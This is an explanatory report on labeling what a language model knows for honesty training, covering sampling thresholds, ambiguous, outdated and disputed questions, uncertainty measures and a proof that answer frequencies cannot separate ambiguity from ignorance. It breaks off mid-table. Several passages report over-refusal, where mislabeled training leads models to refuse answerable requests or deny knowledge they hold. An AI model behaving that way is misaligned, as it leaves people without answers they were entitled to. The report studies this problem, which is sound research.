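# Ambiguous, outdated and disputed questions in labeling what a language model knows

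## How do builders decide whether a model knows an answer?

Builders train honesty in a language model partly through knowledge labeling, the practice of marking questions as known or unknown to that particular model. A language model builds its answers from patterns it learned in training, and when it lacks the relevant fact, it often produces a plausible answer anyway, an error known as hallucination. One remedy is further training on honesty data, which are examples in which the model answers the questions it can and says "I don't know" to the rest. Each example has a knowledge label, "known" or "unknown", that determines which of the two responses the model should learn.

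Builders infer whether a model knows an answer from its behavior, since they can't observe this directly. They ask the model the question, usually several times, and compare its answers with the reference answer stored in the dataset. This works well for "What is the capital of France?" but badly when the question has several readings, the fact has changed, or informed people disagree about the answer. In those cases, a model can give answers that vary or don't match the reference without lacking knowledge.

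### Why each model needs its own labels

Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) point out in *Alignment for Honesty* that the boundary between known and unknown depends on the model, whereas humans define the boundary between harmless and harmful. A large model may always recall a fact that a small one lacks, so the same question can need a different label for each. Instructions for making a poison are harmful whichever model gives them, so people can label them once.

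*Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested how a model's truthfulness changes when its training labels are based on another model's answers. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat, an early open chat model, on labels for TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia questions. They counted a response as truthful if the model answered correctly or refused a question labeled "unknown". With labels based on its own answers, the model responded truthfully to 74.75 percent of the test questions. That figure fell to 69.0 percent with labels based on Mistral's answers and 61.9 percent with labels based on Baichuan's. Part of the drop occurred because the borrowed datasets contained a great many "I don't know" examples, which made the model more likely to refuse questions in general. With Baichuan's labels it answered only 8.85 percent of the questions correctly,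 compared with 28.57 percent with its own.

Training a model on reference answers alone, without labeling what it knows, also trains it to guess, because some of those answers are facts it does not know. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 8,000 TriviaQA questions, supplying the reference answer wherever the model had failed. The model was very unlikely to know the answers to about a quarter of these questions. They then tested it on 1,000 questions that it had previously answered without error. Accuracy dropped to 87.7 percent, whereas the versions trained to say "I don't know" stayed near 96 percent.

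### Sampling, matching and the threshold

The standard procedure has five steps.

1. The builder puts the question to the model *n* times, often ten, with random sampling switched on so that the answers can differ.
2. A program or a second model checks each answer against the reference answer.
3. The builder computes the share correct, *s* = *c*/*n*, where *c* is the number of matching answers.
4. The question counts as known if *s* reaches a threshold τ, and as unknown otherwise.
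5. A known question gets a correct answer as its training target, often one that the model itself produced. An unknown question gets a fixed refusal.

Builders make choices at every step, including how to match a model's reply to the reference answer. Cheng and colleagues checked whether the reference answer appears as a string in the reply. They cite about 90 percent agreement with human graders on TriviaQA and somewhat over 80 percent on Natural Questions, a set of real queries to Google. So the labels contain some error even when the questions themselves pose no difficulty.

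*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023), the earliest of the well-known versions, took one answer per question, without sampling, and compared it with the reference. It then trained the model on the reference answer followed by "I am sure" if the model's answer had matched and "I am unsure" if it had not. A second variant did not use the reference for labeling. It drew ten answers per question and measured how widely they spread. It then marked the half of the questions with the widest spread as uncertain, so half of any dataset gets that label regardless of how much the model knows.

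The later versions sample answers but use very different thresholds. Yang and colleagues set τ at 0.1, so a question counts as known if at least one answer in ten is correct. Cheng and colleagues set it at 1.0, which requires all ten to be correct. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, drew 256 answers per question to build one of their comparison models, and replaced the target with "I don't know" only if none was correct. A question that a model gets right four times in ten is known under two of these rules and unknown under the third. The threshold is partly a choice about how confident a model should be before it answers, and Cheng and colleagues found that raising it produces a model that refuses more often and makes fewer errors.

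Later pipelines are more elaborate. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) took crowd-sourced replies to 3,468 ordinary prompts and tested which statements in them a base model could recall unaided. A helper model broke each reply into single claims and wrote five differently worded questions about every claim that required factual knowledge. The base model answered each question twice, and the helper judged whether each answer entailed the claim, contradicted it or had no bearing on it. A claim counted as known if at least two of the five questions drew an entailing answer and at most two drew a contradicting one. For Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, 79.4 percent of 39,853 such claims passed. The helper rewrote the replies without the claims that failed and, where too little remained, substituted a refusal.

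The method reduced false statements but led the model to refuse many more requests. When asked for 500 biographies, the model trained on the original replies refused four, and Wikipedia supported 36.0 percent of its claims. Training on the rewritten replies raised the supported share to 56.2 percent, but the model refused 252 of the 500 requests.

The allowance for contradictions is meant to handle badly specified questions. An overly open question can have several valid answers, and the helper may mark some of them as contradicting the claim. When Becker and colleagues removed the allowance, the share of claims labeled as known fell from 79.4 to 62.3 percent, and the model's later performance suggested that most of the additional claims it lost were correct. When they dropped the contradiction test altogether, 84.7 percent of claims passed and the resulting model made more false statements.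 The allowance is a compromise between losing correct claims and making false ones, but it doesn't distinguish contradictions caused by a loose question from those caused by a gap in the model's knowledge.

### The assumption of a single answer

All these procedures assume that the question has one clear reading, that its answer doesn't change over time, and that informed people agree on it. If so, a model's failure to match the reference answer is decent evidence that it doesn't know the answer. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) builds these assumptions into its definition of knowing as the ability to give the correct answer, since it counts only the single reference answer as correct.

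In *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025) try to predict from a model's internal states, before it produces a word, whether it will answer correctly. They concede that some ambiguity may remain in their benchmarks but "treat such aleatoric effects as negligible", and they exclude contentious questions from their scope. This simplification is fair for comparing methods on curated questions with short answers, but it is much less safe for a builder labeling questions from real users, which are often ambiguous. At least one recent pipeline, described in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, includes a review step that finds questions dependent on a particular source or date and changes their target answer to "I don't know".

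The village, answers and counts in this table are invented to show what the assumption hides. For each question, the model gives six answers of one kind and four of another, and the four happen to match the reference.

| Question | Six answers | Four answers (match the reference) | Share correct | Label if τ is above 0.4 | Source of the split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In what year did the library in Ashby Fen open? | 1907 | 1911 | 0.4 | Unknown | The model lacks the fact |
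| When was the last time the Giants went to the playoffs? | A season of the New York football team | A season of the San Francisco baseball team | 0.4 | Unknown | Two teams share a name |
| What is the largest economy in Africa? | Nigeria | South Africa | 0.4 | Unknown | First place has changed hands |
| Were the Middle Ages the Dark Ages? | Yes, at least the early centuries | No, the name misleads | 0.4 | Unknown | Informed people disagree |

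Only the library question shows ignorance. It has one reading and one answer that doesn't change over time, and the model is guessing between two years. The other three questions illustrate confounds, which are causes other than ignorance that produce the same pattern of answers.

The Giants question is ambiguous, meaning that it has two or more reasonable readings with different answers. A model could know both teams' playoff history perfectly and still split its answers six to four, because the wording doesn't specify a team. "Name a country that borders France" has one reading and many correct answers, so it is a multi-answer question rather than an ambiguous one. But "Belgium" will still be marked wrong if the dataset stores only "Spain".

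The question about Africa is time-sensitive, meaning that its correct answer can change over time, unlike an evergreen question such as one about the boiling point of water. Nigeria and South Africa have each held first place since 2010. Texts from different years name different countries, and a model trained on both kinds of text can produce both answers. A fact can also change after the training cutoff, the date after which a model's training data holds little or nothing. Such a fact has drifted, and a model that correctly learned the old answer may fail to match an up-to-date reference answer.

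The question about the Middle Ages is disputed, meaning that informed people or reliable sources disagree on the answer even after the question's wording and date are settled. Two historians can agree on which centuries they mean and still disagree on whether the decline in those centuries justifies the name. A model that alternates between the two views may accurately reflect the literature.

Some real questions fit more than one row. "The last time" makes the Giants question time-sensitive as well as ambiguous, and the ranking of African economies depends on whether one compares them at market exchange rates or by purchasing power.

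### Two kinds of uncertainty, and how researchers score them

The usual terms for this difference, epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, come from statistics. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and more or better training can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the question or the world, and it remains even when the model knows everything relevant. The library question involves epistemic uncertainty, while the Giants question involves mainly aleatoric uncertainty. A drifted fact doesn't fit neatly into either category, because the model lacks the newer information but may be confident in the older answer.

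Semantic entropy is a common measure of how uncertain a model is. A program groups sampled answers by meaning, so that "1911" and "it opened in 1911" count as one, and then computes *H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is the share of answers in each group. Ten answers with the same meaning give zero. A six-to-four split, which every question in the table has, gives about 0.67, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two groups. Labeling by spread instead of using a reference answer, as in the second variant of Zhang and colleagues, therefore does not distinguish these questions. A larger sample would give more precise proportions but would not show what caused them, and there is a formal proof of this limit.

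Researchers use two statistics to compare such measures. AUROC is the chance that a measure ranks a random positive case, such as a question the model can answer, above a random negative one, such as a question it cannot; 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. PRR, the prediction rejection ratio, is based on how much accuracy rises among the remaining answers as the most uncertain ones are discarded. It gives the share of the possible gain that a measure achieves, from 0 for discarding at random to 1 for the ideal order. Chen and colleagues' best measure reached an AUROC of 0.719 and a PRR of 0.433 on TriviaQA with a 14-billion-parameter model.

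Both statistics depend on the labels treated as the truth. Chen and colleagues count a TriviaQA question as known if the model's most likely answer overlaps enough with the reference answer. If the model's top answer to the Giants question were about the other team, a measure that correctly recognized that the model can answer the question would lose points.

### What a wrong label teaches

With τ at 1.0, all four questions in the table receive the target "I don't know". That target is right for the library question. For the other three, it trains the model to deny knowledge it has, and the model may learn to do the same on clear questions about football or medieval history. Pan and colleagues call this failure over-refusal.

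With τ at 0.1, all four questions count as known, and the target is a bare answer that matches the reference, such as a baseball season with no team named, a country with no date, or one side of a historical argument. The model then learns to answer confidently where it should not. Using the share of correct answers as a graded signal does not remove the problem. In one variant, Yang and colleagues train the model to state its success rate as its confidence. On the Giants question, it would claim to be 40 percent sure of a fact it may know completely.

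Experimental evidence suggests that noisy labels cause both kinds of harm. In *Purging the Gray Zone*, An, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a property from a model's internal activations, to predict which questions the model would get right. They kept only the quarter of questions on which the probe was most confident. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this raised a combined score for answering and refusing well, compared with training on labels from plain accuracy, from 74.4 to 77.1 on TriviaQA and from 25.4 to 30.7 on SimpleQA, a harder set of short factual questions. However, they were concerned with noise from lucky guesses and formatting errors, and their probe learns from the same accuracy labels. It is unknown how much of the gain comes from removing ambiguous, outdated or disputed questions.

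Discarding the questions in the middle would not catch every case. An and colleagues also tested a stricter rule that keeps a question only if all ten answers are right or all ten are wrong. That rule would discard every question in the table, including the one genuine example of ignorance. But it would still keep a question if the model gave the same outdated answer ten times, and would count it as firmly known if the reference is equally outdated or firmly unknown if the reference is newer.

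Ordinary testing can miss the damage because builders often label the test questions the same way. Cheng and colleagues' truthfulness measure gives a model credit for refusing any question that the procedure has marked unknown, so a model that has learned to say "I don't know" when asked about the Giants would score as truthful.

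## How does an ambiguous question distort the label?

When a question has several readings, the dataset usually stores the answer to only one of them. A model's answer may then differ from the reference because the model doesn't know the stored answer or because it took a different reading, but the labeling procedure treats every mismatch as missing knowledge.

### Kinds of ambiguity

In *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026) divide ambiguous questions, which they call underspecified, into four kinds according to what the wording leaves open. The first kind lacks a necessary component. "Ok Google, what's the capital?", from a collection of requests called CoCoNot, doesn't name a country. The second contains an unclear reference, such as "the Giants" in the playoff question, which comes from CLAMBER, a benchmark of ambiguous queries. The third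 has a clear general meaning but unclear granularity (level of detail) or perspective. For example, the date the First World War broke out depends on whether the question is about the political or the military outbreak. The fourth has an unclear standard. "Recommend the best smartwatches available in 2023" doesn't specify what makes a watch the best.

These kinds of ambiguity affect the matching step differently. An unclear reference usually produces a short list of competing answers, and the dataset stores only one. With unclear granularity, two answers can both be true of the same event. *A²Search* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on training models to find several valid answers, gives the example "Where was the place of death of Hayranidil Kadın's husband?" The reference answer is Constantinople. A model that names the Çırağan Palace, which stood in that city, is more precise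 but fails the match. With an unclear standard, the question has no fixed list of readings, so any single reference answer is close to arbitrary.

Builders can't always find ambiguity by reading the question. *AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020) gives the example "When did harry potter and the sorcerer's stone movie come out?", which looks clear, but Wikipedia lists a London premiere on 4 November 2001 and a general release on 16 November. In a random sample of 100 items from the paper's dataset, the most common problem, at 39 percent, was that the question didn't make clear which event it meant. One user asked in which season two characters of *Grey's Anatomy* get married, and the answer is season 5 for the informal wedding and season 7 for the legal one. Unclear references to people or things accounted for 23 percent and dependence on time for 13 percent, with some overlap.

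### How common ambiguous questions are

Min and colleagues also produced the best-known estimate of how common ambiguity is. They gave crowd workers 14,042 questions from Natural Questions and told them to search Wikipedia for every plausible answer. The workers found two or more answers for over half of the questions in the development and test portions. The share depends partly on how thoroughly people search. It was 47 percent in the training portion, where one worker handled each question and nobody checked the result. It was 56 percent in the test portion, which had two workers per question and a checker, but also contained more difficult questions.

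Huang and colleagues used a language model to judge whether a question's wording alone leaves the intended answer open. It flagged 15.9 percent of a TriviaQA sample and 53.4 percent of FRAMES, a set of questions that require several steps of reasoning. Part of this difference comes from who wrote the questions. Quiz writers know the answer and include enough detail to single it out, whereas people who type a query into Google usually don't know what they need to specify. Huang and colleagues chose not to select their classifier using AmbigQA's labels because its crowd workers had applied inconsistent thresholds, and because the instruction to list every plausible answer in Wikipedia had produced a much finer notion of ambiguity that depends on outside knowledge.

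Zhang, Niu and colleagues counted a question as having another valid answer only if they found evidence for one. Five models with a search tool each answered every question 16 times. Four other models then checked whether the retrieved text supported the answers that differed from the reference, and at least three had to agree that it did. By this test, 19.3 percent of 15,000 training questions from Natural Questions had another valid answer, well below the 47 percent that AmbigQA's workers found in the dataset's training portion.

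The researchers discarded all of a model's answers to a question if none of its 16 attempts gave the reference answer, because they assumed it couldn't solve the problem. Their method therefore misses any model that consistently chose a different reading of the question, even though such a model is the most likely to receive a firm but false "unknown" label.

Automatic question writing can add to the problem. *Identifying and Resolving Pitfalls of Knowledge-Based VQA Benchmarks* (2026) examined two sets of questions about pictures and found that 59 percent of one and 47 percent of the other were ambiguous, mainly because the software that generated them had dropped qualifiers. For instance, "How big can this plant become?" could be answered with a height or a diameter. Even datasets for testing abstention contain ambiguous questions. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*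 (2026) found suspicious labels on 17.2 percent of one subset, partly because heavily underspecified questions were marked "answerable" and given a narrow reference answer.

None of these percentages is the share of wrong labels. If a model and an annotator both assume that the Harry Potter question is about the general release, the label is correct. That share depends on how often the model and the annotator interpret a question differently.

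### What better wording does to accuracy

Huang and colleagues tried to measure how many apparent failures come from the wording of the question. To find a model that could identify underspecified questions, they collected 855 questions that already had suitable labels, about half of them underspecified, and tested ten open models as classifiers. Qwen3-4B, a small model that reasons before it answers, did best, with 71 percent accuracy on these questions and 77 percent on another 150 that an author with training in linguistics had reviewed. Because it was wrong about a quarter of the time, many of the TriviaQA questions it flagged could be false alarms.

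GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash then answered 3,824 questions from four datasets, without any supporting passages. In every dataset, both scored significantly lower on the flagged questions than on the rest. The gap alone doesn't prove that ambiguity caused the errors, because vague questions may also concern more obscure facts. So the researchers had each model rewrite the flagged questions in fully specified form and had the other model answer the rewrites, keeping the reference answers the same. The table gives two scores in percent: F1, which measures how many words an answer shares with the reference, and the share of answers that a language model judged to agree with the reference.

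| Dataset | Answering model | F1, original | F1, rewritten | Judge, original | Judge, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | GPT-4o | 37.0 | 57.3 | 58.0 | 73.4 |
| Natural Questions | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.8 | 50.0 | 54.9 | 68.1 |
| HotpotQA | GPT-4o | 34.6 | 51.8 | 42.2 | 61.3 |
| HotpotQA | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41.2 | 50.6 | 45.3 | 60.5 |
| TriviaQA | GPT-4o | 75.8 | 83.6 | 84.3 | 92.8 |
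| TriviaQA | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.0 | 74.4 | 84.3 | 87.6 |
| FRAMES | GPT-4o | 24.4 | 41.6 | 27.2 | 51.5 |
| FRAMES | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.1 | 46.5 | 42.0 | 54.6 |

Rewriting raised every score except Gemini's F1 on TriviaQA, which fell by 1.6 points. The judge's score for the same answers rose by 3.3 points, so the drop in F1 probably comes from how Gemini phrased its answers. The scoring method also made a large difference on the original Natural Questions items, where GPT-4o scored 21 points higher with the judge than with F1. The gain from rewriting was about as large.

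The experiment only partly supports the conclusion that the models already knew these answers and that an "unknown" label would have been false, because the rewriter saw the reference answer. Huang and colleagues supplied it to specify the intended reading, and they describe the results as an upper bound. They also checked that the rewrites shared few words with the answers, but a rewrite can make a question easier without containing the answer.

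In two of the paper's own examples, rewriting the question also made it easier. One TriviaQA question asks "Which month of the year came second in the Roman calendar?" GPT-4o answered February, but the reference answer is April. The rewritten question mentions that March counted as the first month, so the model only needs to know that April follows March. A FRAMES question asks who was King of Siam during the sixth-deadliest single-day terrorist attack in American history. The rewriter replaced that description with the name and date of the attack, the Bath School bombing of May 1927, so the model no longer had to identify the attack, which was the hardest step.

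In the example that gives the paper its title, GPT-4o answered that the richest club in "the championship" was Leicester City, while the reference answer was Manchester City. The rewriter changed the question to ask which club in the English Premier League had the highest revenue. The English Championship is the division below the Premier League, so the rewriter had changed the competition to match the reference answer. GPT-4o answered the new question correctly, but that doesn't show whether it knew the answer to the original one.

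A better answer to a rewritten question is good evidence of knowledge when the rewriter picks one reading and adds little else. Another TriviaQA question asks who wrote the piece known as "The Wedding March" or "Here Comes The Bride", although those titles usually refer to works by different composers. Gemini answered Wagner, but the reference answer was Mendelssohn. When the rewritten question specified the march from *A Midsummer Night's Dream*, Gemini answered Mendelssohn, so labeling the original question "unknown" would have been a mistake.

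The researchers rewrote only the flagged questions, so it is unclear how many of the gains came from hints added in the rewriting. Rewriting clear questions with the same access to the answers would show how much a model gains from the hints alone.

Rewrites that don't favor one answer produce a much smaller gain, if any. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested ten models on a sample from AmbigQA, a dataset in which workers wrote a separate question for each reading they found of an ambiguous one. GPT-4.1 answered 53.2 percent of the 575 ambiguous originals correctly and 55.0 percent of the 2,460 rewrites, but eight of the ten models did worse on the rewrites.

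The two experiments require different amounts of knowledge. Huang and colleagues steer the model toward the one stored answer, whereas the AmbigQA rewrites require all the answers, including obscure ones. GPT-4.1 got every rewrite right for only 21.4 percent of the ambiguous questions. A model therefore often knows the answer under one reading but not another. In that case a single label for the original question can't be right, so each reading needs its own knowledge label.

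Ambiguous questions may also be somewhat harder in themselves. In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) scored answers to AmbigQA questions against every plausible reference and counted the best match, which favors ambiguous questions. Even so, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model got 60.2 percent of the ambiguous questions right, compared with 63.1 percent of the clear ones. Some "unknown" labels on ambiguous questions are therefore correct, and reversing them all would introduce new errors.

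### Several valid answers look like ignorance

Some builders label questions by how uncertain the model seems, and ambiguity can distort these labels as well as those based on accuracy. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tested how different types of question affect measures of uncertainty, using 539 sets of three matched questions. The researchers started from *MAQA* (2024), a dataset of questions with several correct answers. GPT-5 drafted three versions of each question, and human annotators checked, edited or rejected them.

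Of the three versions of each question, the clear one has a single correct answer. The multi-answer version accepts any one of several correct answers, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The vague version omits a detail that the model would have to ask for. An example in the drafting instructions is "Which Indo-Aryan language, mainly spoken in that region, is officially recognized in India?" Annotators had to confirm that no reading of a vague question was much more likely than the others. The three versions share a subject and have answers of similar length, so differences in measured uncertainty should come from the type of question.

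The researchers applied 16 uncertainty measures to five models, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4.1. The table gives the average PRR, a score for how well a measure singles out the wrong answers. Semantic density measures how much of the model's probability goes to answers close in meaning to its main answer.

| Measure | Clear questions | Multi-answer questions | Clear and vague questions | All three types |
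|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| Range across all 16 measures | 0.448 to 0.644 | 0.262 to 0.429 | 0.336 to 0.453 | 0.308 to 0.426 |

Every measure did best on clear questions. The best result on multi-answer questions, 0.429, is lower than the worst result on clear ones. Yet the models did not know much less about the multi-answer questions. GPT-4.1 answered 91.8 percent of them correctly, compared with 94.8 percent of the clear ones, and the small Llama model did better on them, with 76.3 percent against 68.6 percent.

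If a model knows *N* correct answers to an ambiguous question and gives each equally often, each has probability 1/*N* and the semantic entropy is ln *N*, which is 1.61 for five answers. A model that is guessing between two dates for the opening of the Ashby Fen library can't score higher than ln 2, or 0.69. A builder who treats high entropy as ignorance would therefore be more likely to label the model with five correct answers ignorant than the model that is guessing.

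Labels based on matching can fail in the same way if the dataset stores only one of the five answers. Each sampled answer then matches with probability 0.2. The chance that at least one of ten matches is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent, so the question usually counts as known when the threshold τ is 0.1. The chance that all ten match is about one in ten million, so the question almost always counts as unknown when τ is 1.0. Storing all five answers fixes this label, but it doesn't help a builder who labels by spread.

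The error can be worse for a model that knows more. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the PRR of semantic density fell from 0.814 on clear questions to 0.320 on multi-answer ones. The PRR of the confidence the model stated in words fell from 0.764 to 0.076, barely better than rejecting answers at random. The effect was mixed for two smaller models, with four of the 16 measures improving slightly for the 8-billion-parameter Llama and seven for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The researchers suggest that a small model may know only one valid answer and repeat it, while a large one knows several and alternates between them.

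An ambiguous question has the same effect when a model alternates between readings. Staliūnaitė and colleagues give the example "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?" The game has 256 levels, but its difficulty stops rising after level 21, so both numbers are valid answers. A program they trained to predict errors from semantic entropy estimated a 73.8 percent chance of a wrong answer.

### A vague question can look like knowledge

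On the vague questions in *Why Don't You Know?*, models usually settled on one reading rather than alternating between readings, and answered with apparent confidence. Their uncertainty scores were lower than for wrong answers to the other questions, even though the wording gave them no basis for choosing a reading. They rarely asked what the user meant. The small Llama model did so for 3.5 percent of the vague questions, the Qwen model for 0.7 percent and the other three for none.

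These rates are probably low partly because the models were told to reply in one sentence and give only the answer. But Su and Cardie also found few requests for clarification. Claude 3.5 Haiku had the highest rate on ambiguous questions, 4.9 percent, and it asked about as often when the question was clear.

When a model always interprets an ambiguous question the same way, the label depends on whether the annotator chose the same interpretation, even though that choice doesn't change what the model knows. Suppose a model knows the playoff history of both Giants teams but always interprets a question about the Giants as being about football. All ten of its answers agree, so its semantic entropy is zero. At any threshold, the question counts as known if the reference answer is the football season, because all ten answers match, and as unknown if the reference is the baseball season, because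 none do.

The strict rule that An and colleagues tested would keep the Giants question in both cases, because either all ten answers match or none do. A question can also be labeled "known" when the model knows the answer to only one of its meanings. If the model knew only the football team's history, its answers would still match the football reference every time.

The PRR figures for vague questions don't measure how often such labels are wrong. *Why Don't You Know?* counted a response to a vague question as correct only if it asked for clarification, pointed out the ambiguity or declined to answer. It counted any definite answer as an error, even one that was true on a reasonable reading. Since the models nearly always gave a definite answer, a measure could score well only by assigning high uncertainty to vague questions.

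That is a sensible test for an assistant that should ask before answering, but it doesn't test whether a measure detects ignorance. A measure would lose points for correctly indicating that the model knew the answer on every reading. The drop in semantic entropy's PRR from 0.589 to 0.444 therefore shows that it often fails to flag vague questions. To find out how many labels are false, a builder would have to check the model's knowledge of each reading separately.

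The overall pattern also appeared in two newer reasoning models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, on the five measures that don't require access to a model's probabilities. For GPT-5.4, the measure that scored best on clear questions fell from 0.745 on those to 0.392 on multi-answer questions and 0.435 on the mixture of clear and vague ones. The score for the model's stated confidence fell less on that mixture, from 0.625 to 0.577.

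Ambiguity can widen the spread of a model's answers or leave it narrow, so the spread is a poor sign of whether a question is ambiguous. On AmbigQA, Staliūnaitė and colleagues found that semantic entropy from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model separated ambiguous questions from clear ones with an AUROC of only 0.54. Semantic entropy also predicted errors less well on the ambiguous questions, where low-entropy answers were wrong nearly as often as high-entropy ones.

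## Can repeated sampling tell ambiguity from ignorance?

Semantic entropy can't distinguish the library question from the Giants question when a model splits its answers six to four on both. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2026) proved that no formula based only on how often the model gives each answer can distinguish them. Repeated sampling is still a good way to find answers that are likely to be wrong, but finding out why the answers disagree is a different task.

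### Splitting uncertainty into two parts

The proof compares two probability distributions over the possible answers to a question, after grouping answers with the same meaning. The model's distribution, *p*, is the probability that the model gives each answer, and repeated sampling estimates it. The true distribution, *p*∗, is how probability should be shared among the correct answers. For "Which hormone do I lack if I have type 1 diabetes?", *p*∗ assigns all the probability to insulin. For "Which medication should I take for type 2 diabetes?", *p*∗ divides the probability among metformin, sulfonylureas and several other drugs.

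Tomov and colleagues define total uncertainty as the cross-entropy of the two distributions, −Σ *p*∗ ln *p*, which is large when the model gives little probability to correct answers. It splits exactly into two parts:

−Σ *p*∗ ln *p* = *H*(*p*∗) + KL(*p*∗ ‖ *p*)

*H*(*p*∗), the entropy of the true distribution, is the aleatoric part and doesn't depend on the model. The epistemic part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(*p*∗ ‖ *p*) = Σ *p*∗ ln(*p*∗/*p*). It measures how far the model's distribution is from the true one and is zero only when the two are identical.

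A knowledge label should depend on the epistemic part. Semantic entropy is *H*(*p*), the entropy of the model's own answers, which is neither part. It can serve as a proxy for the epistemic part only if the two are related.

### Why spread shows ignorance when one answer is right

A single right answer provides that tie. The true distribution then gives that answer a probability of 1, so the aleatoric part is zero and the epistemic part is −ln of the probability that the model gives to the right answer. If the model's answers are widely spread, none of them has a high probability, including the right one. On the library question, the model gives at most 0.6 to the correct year, so the epistemic part is at least −ln 0.6, or 0.51. Tomov and colleagues prove more generally that if the entropy is at least δ, the epistemic part is at least −ln α, where α is the highest probability that any one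 answer can have at that entropy.

Low entropy is weaker evidence of knowledge, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time. But a model that is accurate on average can't do this often. Let *L* be the model's average loss, where the loss on a question is −ln of the probability the model gives to the right answer. Let *P* be the share of questions with low entropy, and let γ be the lowest probability the model gives to its top answer on any of them. The chance that the top answer to a low-entropy question is wrong is then at most *L* / (−ln(1 − γ) × *P*). For example, if γ is 0.9, *P* is 0.8 and *L* is 0.3, the limit is about 16 percent. This limit rises with the average loss, so it guarantees little on a set of obscure facts.

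### Why the link breaks when several answers are right

Suppose a model gives answer A with probability 0.6 and answer B with probability 0.4. The table shows how the two parts of its uncertainty depend on which answers are correct.

| Correct answers | *p*∗ | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both, in the model's own proportions | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Both, equally | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.69 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
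| Only A | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Only B | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The epistemic part ranges from 0 to −ln 0.4, or about 0.92, but the model behaves identically in all four rows. Any score that depends only on *p*, such as the entropy, the number of distinct answers or the share of the top answer, is therefore the same in every row.

Tomov and colleagues call this the non-identifiability of epistemic uncertainty. For any distribution *p* over *K* ≥ 2 answers, and any function *f*(*p*), there are two possible true distributions, *p*₁∗ and *p*₂∗, such that

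KL(*p*₁∗ ‖ *p*) = 0 and KL(*p*₂∗ ‖ *p*) ≥ ln *K*.

This means that the same behavior is compatible with no ignorance and with a great deal of it. To prove this, first let *p*₁∗ equal *p*, which makes the divergence zero. Then let *p*₂∗ put all its probability on the answer with the lowest probability under *p*. That probability is at most 1/*K*, so the divergence is at least ln *K*. *f*(*p*) is the same in both cases because *p* is the same. In the example, the lower bound is ln 2, or about 0.69, and the actual divergence is 0.92.

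The proof assumes that *p* is known exactly, so drawing more samples doesn't help. Low entropy is not a reliable sign of knowledge either. If A and B are equally correct and the model gives A with probability 0.99, its entropy is close to zero but the epistemic part is 1.61.

Asking several models instead of one doesn't solve the problem either. A standard measure here is mutual information, which is the entropy of the models' averaged distribution minus the average entropy of the individual models. It is high when each model is confident but they disagree. If the question has one right answer, at least one of them must be wrong. But if one model always answers A, another always answers B, and both answers are equally correct, mutual information is at its maximum even though the averaged distribution is right.

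The proof shows that knowledge and ignorance can look the same, but not how often they do. It also assumes the builder doesn't know how ambiguous the question is. If the builder knew that many answers were about equally correct, entropy would become informative again, but with the opposite meaning, because a model with widely spread answers would be closer to the truth than one that repeated a single answer. The proof covers only functions of *p*, so it doesn't rule out methods that also use other evidence, such as the wording of the question.

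### Does the proof apply to vague questions?

Tomov and colleagues study clear questions with several valid answers. They exclude vague questions, such as the one about the Giants, because a clarification can remove that kind of ambiguity. But a builder who labels by sampling usually has no clarification, so the same problem arises with vague questions.

In *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023) write the probability that a model gives an answer as a sum over all readings of the question, where each term is the probability of the reading times the probability of the answer under that reading. A model that knows both teams' playoff history and assumes football 60 percent of the time will split its answers six to four, as will a model that always assumes football and guesses between two seasons at the same odds.

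A person could tell these cases apart by looking up the answers, because one pair belongs to two different teams and the other to a single team. A score based only on how often each answer occurs doesn't use that information.

### How the measures perform in practice

To test their argument, Tomov and colleagues needed questions with a known *p*∗. They added answer probabilities to two existing datasets, MAQA and AmbigQA, to create MAQA∗ with 468 questions and AmbigQA∗ with 2,553. A language model first rewrote each question to ask for exactly one answer, such as "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?", and picked out a keyword. The researchers then searched about 65 million passages from English Wikipedia for ones containing both the keyword and a candidate answer. A second model checked whether each of these passages stated the fact.

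Each answer's probability was its share of the confirmed passages. For the fire triangle, the search found 31 passages for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, which gives probabilities of 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29. For "What is the name of one princess in Frozen?", it found 188 passages for Elsa and 91 for Anna.

The researchers tested three families of models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, each in a base version and a version trained to follow instructions. For comparison, they used TriviaQA, where each question has a single right answer. They scored each measure by the chance that it correctly ranks two questions by the size of the epistemic part, which is on the same scale as AUROC. The table gives the range across the six models.

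| Measure | What it uses | TriviaQA | MAQA∗ | AmbigQA∗ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
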